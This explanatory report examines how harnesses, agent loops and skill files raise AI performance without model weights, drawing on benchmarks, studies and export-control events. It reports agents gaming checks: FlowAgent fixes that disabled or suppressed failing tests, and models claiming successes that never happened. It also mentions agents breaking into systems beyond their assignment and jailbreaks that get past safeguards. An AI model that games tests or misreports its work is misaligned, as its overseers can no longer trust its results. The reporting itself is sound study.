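# How Prompts, Harnesses and Agent Loops Spread AI Capability Without Model Weights

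## What can spread when model weights do not

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. How much a person gets out of one depends partly on the model and partly on the wording of the request, the software that lets the model run programs and read files, and the written procedures for particular jobs. Everything around the model is text and code, so anyone can post it on a forum or in a public code repository. A stranger can use it the same afternoon with a model that has never left its developer's servers.

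The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model, stay on the servers. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a customer of a hosted model sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights.

### Why policy settled on weights

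The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out why developers should guard the weights in particular. A model's weights hold the results of all the spending on data, research and computing. By the figures RAND cited, the computing alone cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that spending. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, but RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the developer cannot monitor how the copy is used.

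Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember and take elsewhere. The file for a leading model runs to terabytes, so copying it is slow and noticeable, and most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the weights.

Regulators also focused on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and the next administration abandoned that May, extended export controls to weights. California's law on frontier models (the most capable of their time) requires developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Signatories to the EU's code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to protecting their models from theft, except those less capable than a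 model already available for download. The exemption fits RAND's reasoning, because guarding one copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, achieves nothing.

Techniques are much harder to protect this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a later RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the know-how that improves AI systems, from training methods down to prompts and harnesses. This know-how is found in code, documents, chat channels and people's memories, and some of it is short enough to pass on in conversation. The paper focuses on companies' secrets, but much of what people use to get more out of models was never secret.

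### One failing test, step by step

A harmless example shows what a technique is and where it is located. A programmer's change to some code can make a test that used to pass fail. Since October 2025, a Google agent called FlowAgent has done part of the work of handling such failures. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent in enough detail to analyze.

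*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions; older papers often call it a scaffold or wrapper. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes from the harness the model's weights and training data, as well as the thing the agent works on, here Google's code.

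1. The user supplies the problem. The programmer wrote the change and a description of what it was for, and people wrote the test. FlowAgent's user does not even type a request, because the failed test starts the run.

2. The harness builds the prompt, meaning the whole text that goes to the model. FlowAgent's harness pastes the description, the changed lines and the error messages into a fixed template. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user does type something, but it is a small part of the total. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows the user's sentence arriving last, after standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on permissions and a description of the computer.

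3. The weights supply the next move. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool: open this file, search for that function, run the tests. Whatever looks like understanding enters here, such as a grasp of the programming language or a good guess that the test still expects last week's price. The weights cannot open a file themselves.

4. The harness carries out the request in a sealed-off environment, adds the result to the prompt and sends the lot back to the model, which returns everything to step 3. This cycle is the agent loop. The tools can be very plain: in *HAFixAgent* (2025), a research system for repairing bugs, the model's every action is a command typed into a terminal. FlowAgent goes round with an average of 21 tool calls and 424,000 tokens per run.

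5. The harness decides when to stop. FlowAgent's limits are 100 tool calls and 30 minutes. Before showing anyone a fix, the harness makes sure that the tests really ran and passed, since a model can report a success that never happened.

6. The user judges the result, and applies it or doesn't.

Google's programmers needed that last step. Three experienced developers reviewed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures and judged 131 of them, or 67%, correct. In daily use, programmers looked at fixes on 65,069 changes and applied them on 28,554. Some of the rejected fixes had made the test pass by disabling it. One told the system to ignore the test, and another wrapped the check in code that suppressed the error. The test result looks the same as it would after a real fix, so only someone who can read the change will notice.

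Ziftci and colleagues report that the prompt already contained clear instructions against this. That fits Gertler and colleagues' point that written guidance in general gives the model more text to take into account but doesn't enforce anything. If a rule has to hold, code in the harness must enforce it.

Written guidance can still help, and there is now a standard format for it. A skill file is a written procedure, often with code, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which each skill has a name, a short description and a body of instructions. The agent sees the name and description from the start, but reads the instructions only if the task seems to call for them. The same folder can also contain scripts. A team that keeps finding gutted tests could write a skill that explains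 how its tests work and what counts as a repair. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025 so that agents from other companies could use the same files.

FlowAgent's weights, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code, have stayed at Google, but most of the technique is already public. The paper prints both prompts, lists the tools, gives the limits, and adds that outsiders could rebuild the logic with ordinary developer software. A harness can also be small. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven coding harnesses, and the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. Codex's harness is public too, and Bolin notes that a user can connect it to any server that supports the same protocol.

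### Better answers and fewer refusals

FlowAgent's loop, like most such techniques, improves a model at something its developer is glad to see it do. Trying to get the best performance a given model can reach on a task is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods, which include prompts that break a task into parts, access to a terminal or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, agent loops, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. None of these changes the model's weights.

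A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input meant to make a model answer requests that its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules) should block. It adds no ability, so at best the user gets what the model could already do.

AI companies don't mind when a good test-fixing harness becomes popular, and they publish many of their own. But when a jailbreak becomes popular, the developer of a hosted model can train against it, add a filter or close accounts. Posting a jailbreak widely also makes it easier for the developer to find. So jailbreaks probably need constant replacement, while a harness can circulate for as long as it stays useful.

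Jailbreaks and harnesses also fail in different ways. When a jailbreak stops working, the user usually sees a refusal, but a harness that suits the model badly just produces worse work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared the same models under different harnesses and found that on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, moving from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Still, Barbaste and colleagues cite a harness, built up by an automated process, that carried over from one model family to another.

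Jailbreaks lose most of their purpose with an open-weight model, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model not to refuse and has no developer's filters to get past. Harnesses and skill files remain as useful as they are with a closed model.

The division is not complete, because changing the harness can alter a model's conduct as well as its competence. A developer's own harness often contains restraints, which a user drops by switching to another. Gertler and colleagues report a preliminary OpenAI result from one security evaluation, in which models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the assignment could be more than 100 times lower under the production harness and instructions than under the research set-up. This is a developer's figure for a single evaluation, and it concerns what agents do unasked rather than whether they refuse requests.

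### Access, technique and skill

To use AI for something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network, a person likewise needs access to a capable enough model, a technique that works on it, and enough skill to direct the work and judge the output. Any two of these are not much use without the third.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some trusted partners back onto Mythos on June 26 and ended the directive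 on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Until then, the prompts and harnesses that people had written for the two models still existed, but most could not be run on them. The order also extended controls well beyond model weights. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated remote use of a model as an export.

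Without technique, a capable model in a bare chat window can only suggest commands, and the user has to run each one and paste back the result. A hosted model may refuse the request before suggesting any commands. The same model can perform several times better with a good harness than with a poor one.

People tend to overlook the skill users need. FlowAgent had an automatic check for success, which most tasks lack, yet gutted tests still reached the programmers. When software can confirm a result, a less expert user can let the loop run until something works. This is partly true of network intrusion, because a login either succeeds or fails. When the harness can't distinguish a sound answer from a plausible one, the user has to. The AI Security Institute accordingly treats malicious users as differing in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts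 and assessing the output, and their computing power.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view when they consider theft. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas the value of a stolen technique depends heavily on what the recipient already has. Their clearest example is a training recipe, which is useless without the computers and engineers to carry it out. Prompts and harnesses require much less, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these could let small teams or even individuals get more out of public models.

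The three can partly substitute for one another. A stronger model can work with a cruder harness, and a good skill file lets people who lack its author's expertise use some of it. The main dispute about shared techniques is how far this substitution goes.

### Telling the causes apart

If more people can do something dangerous with AI this year than last, shared technique is one possible explanation, and an easy one to notice because the posts and repositories are public. But models also get cheaper, by about tenfold a year for the same performance on Gundlach and colleagues' figure, and capable open-weight models keep appearing. Hosted models improve too, so last year's prompt may work better without anyone changing it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also moves capability between companies without anyone copying weights or sharing a harness.

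The cleanest way to isolate the effect of technique is to hold the model fixed and change the harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of Gundlach and colleagues' data, typically runs each model under a general harness and a specialised one on the same tasks, so the model cannot explain a difference in score. Running several models under one harness likewise isolates the effect of the model. Most of the specialised harnesses were built for a single benchmark, however, so an analysis that ignores differences in benchmark difficulty would mistake an easy test for a good harness. Developers can also train a model inside their own harness, in which case part of the gain comes from the combination. For this reason, Gertler and colleagues want every published score to name both the model version and the harness configuration.

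Outside the laboratory, timing can help show why a capability spread. If the model and its price stay the same, but users who adopt a newly published harness start succeeding at things that other users of the model cannot do, that suggests technique was the cause. If success jumps after a price cut while people keep using the same prompts, that suggests cost was the cause. Where the model ran also matters. An intruder who used a downloaded copy got access through open weights, regardless of the harness, and probably needed no jailbreak.

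Model withdrawals like the one in June 2026 offer another test. If users of a harness stopped getting results when the model was withdrawn, the capability depended on access to that model. If they switched the harness to a different model and got similar results, the withdrawn model was not essential, though this would not show whether the harness or the replacement model was responsible. Testing the role of skill requires a separate comparison between novices and experts using the same model and technique. A wide gap between their results would mean that sharing the technique had not shared the capability.

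Two causes often arrive together, as when a new open-weight model comes out with a harness made for it. Dates can't separate their effects in such cases, so someone has to run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one.

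## How much a harness adds to the same model

Researchers who hold a model fixed and swap the harness have found performance differences from zero to more than 40 percentage points. The size of the difference depends on the task, the model, and the quality of the worse harness, since a bad harness is easy to improve on.

### What the extra software does

A harness has six main ways to raise a score while the weights stay as they are.

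- Tools let a model look things up. A model that can run a program reads the result off the screen, where a model without tools has to predict what the program would have printed.
- Context and memory management controls which text the model sees at each step. A long job produces more output than a model can take in at once, so the harness trims or summarises old material and keeps notes in files.
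- Planning prompts have the model write out its steps before acting. The harness can keep showing the list, so that the model doesn't lose track of the goal after fifty commands.
- Calls to other models hand part of the job to a fresh copy, or to a different model, with an empty history and narrower instructions.
- Repeated sampling gives the model several tries. If each independent try succeeds 30% of the time, five tries include at least one success 83% of the time, though the harness still needs a test or a vote to pick it out.
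- Self-checking has the model, or ordinary code, look over an answer before it counts.

Gundlach and colleagues count skill files as part of the harness too.

*AutoHarness* reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, in a recent chess competition. In the paper, the model wrote its own code to check moves against the rules. With this code, it made no illegal moves in any of 145 text-based games and outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro.

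*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model capable of advanced mathematics can still need such simple help. A model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure by itself. A harness gets around that limit by calling the model repeatedly and storing the intermediate results.

Adding parts to a harness does not always improve results. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts one at a time to a minimal coding harness, using a benchmark in which agents write whole programs. Proper file-handling tools and task-specific helper agents gave the steadiest gains. Compressing the context or adding general-purpose helpers with job titles like "architecture design" could make results worse. All the parts together added 7.4 points for one strong Chinese open-weight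 model and 6.2 for another.

### The leaderboard analysis

Gundlach and colleagues studied how much the choice of harness matters across 18 models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their data, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, include the accuracy and cost of each run.

They compared accuracies on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of comparing raw percentages. A rise from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the remaining errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth, so the first probably reflects a bigger improvement in ability. On the logit scale, the first rise is nearly five times as large as the second.

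In the most striking cases, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. Prices for a given level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so that saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress in models. Most specialised harnesses improved accuracy on average, but some did so only by using many more tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues compared harnesses with models using a regression, a statistical fit that shows how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together accounted for about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a term for each model improved the fit, but adding a term for each harness instead improved it more. Because the regression already includes price, this result concerns the scores that a given amount of money buys. It does not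 show that the harness matters more than the model for the best score anyone can reach.

The result also depends on the comparison harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the other harnesses would have looked spectacular next to a model with no tools. With a better general-purpose harness as the baseline, they would presumably have looked ordinary. The specialised harnesses may also be overfitted, meaning that they were tuned to the quirks of one benchmark and would do worse elsewhere. The data also cannot show whether harnesses are improving over time. The leaderboard has paused adding new models, according to its home page, Princeton University's *HAL*, so it won't settle that question soon.

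A later reanalysis weakens the claim that harnesses outweigh models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 30,000 task attempts from the same leaderboard to estimate how much success varied with the model, the harness, the task and their combinations, without adjusting for price. Across all nine benchmarks, the probability that success varied more with the model than with the harness was about 50%. The harness had a clearer effect on which tasks an agent solved, with an estimated 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the harness than with the model.

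Submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, show a similar pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that scores typically spanned 15.6 points when one model appeared under several harnesses and 12 points when one harness appeared with several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest span, fixing 168 of the bugs under one harness and 317 under another. Part of this variation is noise or unrecorded changes, because repeat entries of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points. The entries also came from teams of unequal skill and effort, which may account for some of the apparent effect of the harness. The fairest reading of both datasets seems to be that the harness and the model matter about equally.

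*ReCreate* (2026) reports a comparison of one model under five harnesses on software bugs. Together, the harnesses solved 184 bugs, but the best one solved only 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. Someone who can try several harnesses and tell when a fix works can therefore get more from the model than any one score suggests, so evaluators who test under a single harness can underestimate what it can do.

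### One Claude model under two harnesses

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install whatever the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding harness, lists a score of 77.78% with Claude Opus 4.5. Its page on the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists 42.22% under CORE-Agent, the harness that the leaderboard's team built for this benchmark.

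Changing the harness raised the model's score from 42.22% with CORE-Agent to 77.78%, a gain of 35.56 percentage points. On the benchmark's 45 tasks, the model went from 19 solved to 35. The gain of 16 is equal to about 62% of the 26 tasks it had failed with CORE-Agent. Running the model in the new harness also cost about half as much, $87 against $169, before any discount for reused text.

Each of those scores comes from a single run, and the grading was faulty. When the leaderboard's team checked the Claude Code run by hand, it accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had rejected and dropped one impossible task, which raised the score to 95.5%. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows no corrected figure for CORE-Agent, so comparing 95.5% with 42.22% would exaggerate how much the harness added.

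Members of the same team then repaired the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They corrected 15 faulty tasks and closed off shortcuts in 20, and the repaired version has 39 tasks. The table compares CORE-Agent with each developer's own harness (Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4).

| Model and version of the test | CORE-Agent | Developer's harness | Difference in points | Share of room closed |
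|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | 62% |
| Opus 4.5, repaired | 82.1% | 89.7% | +7.7 | 43% |
| Opus 4.6, repaired | 100% | 92.3% | −7.7 | none |
| GPT-5.4, repaired | 51.3% | 94.9% | +43.6 | 89% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 16 tasks to three, and a gap of three could easily be due to chance. For Opus 4.6, the gap reversed. The Opus comparisons also don't fully isolate the harness's effect, because the models had extended reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 ran at the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, and its gap is far too large to be due to chance.

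Judging from the logs, GPT-5.4 seems to have lost points under CORE-Agent because of how it read results and handled broken code. It got its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, against 1% under Codex, where it usually took the answer from the program's text output. Reading the chart worked well after a clean run, but only about half the time when the model had already given up on the original code. Across all models and harnesses, agents that repaired the broken code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote it from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. Agents repaired the code directly in 82% of cases under Codex and 49% under CORE-Agent.

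### Harnesses written by stronger models

AI models can write harnesses for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a range of models, most of them stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, build harnesses for it without changing its weights. The tasks came from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which ask what characters in a story believe or want, including what one character thinks another believes. Each builder model had 195 labelled questions to experiment with and could write any software it liked around GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 test questions withheld from the builder.

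In the best of 57 runs, GPT-5.5 wrote a harness that raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 without a harness to 0.91. The mean across all runs was 0.76, well above the 0.62 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a harness, and every run beat the starting score. A harness that people designed for such questions scored 0.94, slightly better than the best automatic one.

Much of the gain was specific to the benchmarks. Of the 57 harnesses, 54 sorted questions by benchmark and handled each kind differently, and 31 included code that could answer some questions outright. On BigToM, where many answers follow from whether a character saw something change, code or fixed rules supplied about 94% of the answers in the runs that recorded this. In the best run overall, they supplied 86% of all the answers. A harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 used code or fixed rules for essentially every answer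 and scored 0.88. It is hard to call that an improvement in GPT-5.4-mini, because the harness hardly used the model.

The builders worked out rules from a small sample, and those rules also worked on thousands of questions they had not seen, so this wasn't memorisation. But those questions came from the same four benchmarks, so the scores are weak evidence of how the harnesses would do on other benchmarks. The gains were also smaller where rules were harder to write. On Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs up to four deep, even GPT-5.5's harnesses raised the weak model's score only from 0.57 to 0.80.

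Some of the improvement did not require a stronger builder. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote harnesses for itself, its score rose by 0.17 to 0.22, compared with average gains of 0.27 to 0.31 from the other builders. A good part of the effect therefore comes from having a few labelled examples and the freedom to write code. Scores also improved when the builder reasoned more. With harnesses written by Opus 4.7, the average score was 0.71 at the builder's lowest reasoning setting and 0.86 at its highest.

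### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real networks rather than a benchmark. Ten paid professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university consented, and staff watched the agents throughout and could stop them. Scores combined each finding's technical difficulty and severity.

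Five of the agents used the same model, GPT-5. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built for the purpose, and finished ahead of half the professionals. It scored 38.6 in Codex, beating two professionals, and 19.4 in CyAgent, an older research harness, where it came last among those that scored. The other two GPT-5 agents found nothing, because one refused the task and the other stalled while surveying the network. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, also refused.

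ARTEMIS's longer running time accounts for some of the gap. It divides long jobs into sessions, summarises its progress and starts again with a clear context, and the researchers counted its findings over ten hours. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours. ARTEMIS can also run several helper agents at once. It checks findings in a separate step before submission, although only 55% of its submissions with GPT-5 were valid.

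The model also mattered a great deal. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models from three companies, came second overall with a score of 95.2, 42 points above the GPT-5 version. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 34 points more than CyAgent and 53 more than the two harnesses that found nothing. Each set-up ran only once, and ARTEMIS's designers devised the scoring, so small differences deserve little weight.

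ARTEMIS barely helped on Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think the harness helps a model organise a long, messy job but adds no security knowledge. Tests made of short puzzles therefore don't measure most of what such a harness contributes.

### Whether stronger models need harnesses less

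*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put a single number on such gains. Its measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a harness helps as much as using five times the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The survey drew on published results and covered extra training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, as well as prompts and harnesses. Davidson and colleagues also noted that these methods cost little to develop, so many people besides a model's developer could improve it.

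Those figures describe the models of 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that better models have since absorbed the simpler parts of the harness. Step-by-step instructions written for a weak model may be useless to a strong one. If this continues, harnesses should matter less with each generation of models.

The best evidence that stronger models gain less from a harness comes from software repair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores for the same models under different harnesses. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The smaller room for difference at high scores can't fully explain this narrowing, because it persists on a logit scale, where the ranges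 are about 0.74 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for the Opus models. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a more elaborate harness added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repair score but only 5.5 to a stronger model's.

The theory-of-mind experiment showed the same pattern. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 0.76 without a harness, and the builders' harnesses added 0.11 on average, less than half of what GPT-5.4-mini gained from the same builders. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, the only benchmark on which it had scored badly without a harness. In 9 of 20 comparisons the harness lowered Gemini's score, usually where it had scored well without one.

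Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern before collecting the data, but the results did not support it. The study tested three harnesses and five models on two levels of GAIA. At the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, showed the largest difference between harnesses, 28 points. GPT-5.5 differed by only 6 points, so sensitivity to the harness seemed to vary with the model's family rather than its strength. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. One of the three harnesses also had a different set of tools, so not all of the difference comes from the way it organised the work.

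Differences in task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested ten models, and the pattern they found for bug repair did not hold when agents had to write whole programs or complete open-ended jobs in unfamiliar code. The more complex harness helped the stronger models more on those tasks, apparently because the weaker ones could not make use of it. So the harness tends to matter less on any fixed test as models approach the maximum score, but it matters again when people move on to jobs that models could not attempt before.

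The choice of harness also matters for small, cheap models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and colleagues of six open-source harnesses and three lightweight coding models, in which one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points depending on the harness. Someone with only a modest open-weight model can therefore gain a lot from a good harness that someone else has published.

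*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* suggests that the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions and tricks for finding information, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Parts that limit how much each agent has to keep in view, or that separate the roles of several agents, are more likely to last because their usefulness does not obviously depend on how strong the model is. ARTEMIS's ability to keep working for ten hours is one of the more durable parts. Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to stay important or become more so, though they concede that future models might build the tools they need as they go.

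### Models trained inside their own harness

Training a model inside its developer's own harness could make the two work better together, but it could also make the model less useful in other harnesses and the harness less useful with other models.

In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard's team offered two explanations for Opus 4.5's strong result in Claude Code. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have started to hinder stronger ones. Both explanations fit the older Opus 4.1's result, which was better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code (51% to 42%), but Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent on the repaired benchmark doesn't fit either one well.

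Experiments that control the training are more informative. *CoTrace* (2026) describes improving a model and its harness together. Two stages of training brought gains of 10 and 12 tasks in the paper's own set-up. The gains nearly vanished under a plain harness on a different set of 89 terminal tasks, where the original model solved 18.7 on average, one trained version solved 18.3, and the other solved about one more than the original. Because the tasks changed as well as the harness, the drop can't be attributed to the harness alone. In a software-repair test, the version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, outperformed the original under both its own harness and an outside one.

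*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports better transfer. A model trained in one harness improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others it had not been trained in. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points, and also raised the score in the first harness above what training there alone had achieved. *Harness-S* (2026) falls in between. Its small trained model kept its lead over rival training methods in Claude Code and another outside harness, but scored lower there than in the harness it was trained in. The gains from training in one harness therefore seem to be smaller in other harnesses, but they don't usually disappear.

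For the spread of techniques, it matters more whether a harness refined with one model also helps another. Two experiments tested this. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that an automatic process refined using GPT-5.4. With no further changes, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8% on the same kind of task. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness refined with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. These gains of four to six points are much smaller than the jump from 0.49 to 0.91, but they are probably a better guide to what people get from downloading someone else's harness. Even a modest gain isn't guaranteed, since Liu and colleagues found pairs of harnesses in which the better choice for one model was the worse choice for another.

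Gundlach and colleagues write that if a harness works well only with the model it was developed with, a thief needs both. If it works with any model, a leak such as the accidental release of Claude Code's source in March 2026 could improve many models at once. They also speculate that joint training will favour the largest companies, since an outsider can copy a harness but can't afford to train a leading model inside it. They can't confirm from their data that Anthropic benefits in this way.

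Some developers train their models not to depend on a particular harness. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model trained across many small, interchangeable harnesses for coding, general, visual and security work, because training in just one might tie its problem-solving to that harness's design. A model trained this way should be easier to use with harnesses its developer has never seen.

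## Skill files: written procedures that agents share

A skill file is probably the easiest part of a harness to pass on, because most of it is ordinary prose. Someone who knows how to do a job writes the procedure down, and an agent that fails at the job on its own can follow the instructions. Good skill files help a lot in controlled tests, but most files in circulation are worse than those tested, and people copy and edit them without recording where they came from.

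### What a skill file contains

Anthropic's format requires only one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by the instructions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the official specification, which recommends keeping the instructions under 500 lines and moving longer material into subfolders for scripts, reference documents and other resources.

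An agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its installed skills, about 100 tokens each, and uses the descriptions to decide which skills to load. A skill with a vague description may therefore go unused, however good its instructions are. After loading a skill's instructions, the agent opens the skill's other files only as needed.

The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when the job is finished, and an interface through which an agent can call it. A tool, such as a web search, performs a single action and makes no decisions. An agent uses a plan for one task and then discards it. A prompt template is text with no condition for when to use it.

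Real skill files are usually simpler than that definition suggests, and contain mostly written advice. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 of them and found that the median SKILL.md is roughly 1,200 tokens, or a couple of pages. About 60% of the skills consisted of that one file. In *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), only 14.6% of the GitHub skills came with scripts.

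### How a flood-risk skill reaches a stranger

In one SkillsBench task, an agent has to use flow records from the US Geological Survey to work out which river stations are at risk of flooding. Hydrologists have a standard method, which is to take the logarithm of each year's highest flow and fit a curve called the log-Pearson Type III distribution. The logarithm of the flood to expect once in *T* years is *m* + *Ks*, where *m* is the mean of those logarithms, *s* is their standard deviation, and *K* depends on *T* and on how lopsided the data are.

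This method was presumably in the models' training data, but agents working without help rarely used it. They set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and only 1.9% of attempts passed.

The skill for this task names the right distribution, gives the exact calls to a standard Python library, and explains how to interpret the parameters. Its author can publish the folder in a public repository, and a stranger can then copy it to where their own agent looks for skills. Nobody has to retrain the model or ask its developer for permission.

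The stranger types an ordinary request that doesn't mention the skill. The agent matches the request to the skill's description, loads the instructions and runs the calculation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. A stranger who knows no hydrology can therefore get an answer but may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

### What human-curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, office work and software engineering. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour without AI, and 28 would take more than four hours. Test scripts determine whether the agent has passed. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or their own earlier work, and the rules barred any skill that contained the answer to a particular task.

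Li and colleagues compared three conditions:

- The agent receives only the task.
- The agent also has a folder of human-curated skills, which it must find and load by itself.
- The agent writes its own skills with the help of Anthropic's skill-writing guide, and a fresh session of the same agent attempts the task with them.

They tested 18 configurations, each one model in one harness, with and without the human-curated skills, making three attempts at every task. The skills raised the pass rate in all 18, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points.

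Three of the configurations also went through the self-written condition.

| Configuration | Pass rate without skills | Change in points with human-curated skills | Share of failures these removed | Change in points with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 (to 61.2%) | 32% | −8.1 (to 34.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 (to 66.5%) | 37% | −11.3 (to 35.5%) |
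| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 (to 60.8%) | 39% | −11.5 (to 24.5%) |

If *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ is the pass rate with them, the share of failures removed is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀). This makes it easier to compare agents with different initial pass rates.

Earlier versions of SkillsBench give different figures. Jiang and colleagues quote a gain of 16.2 points from human-curated skills and a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written ones. The reported gain has hardly changed since then, but the reported loss has grown a great deal, so papers that cite SkillsBench as showing that self-written skills make no difference are out of date.

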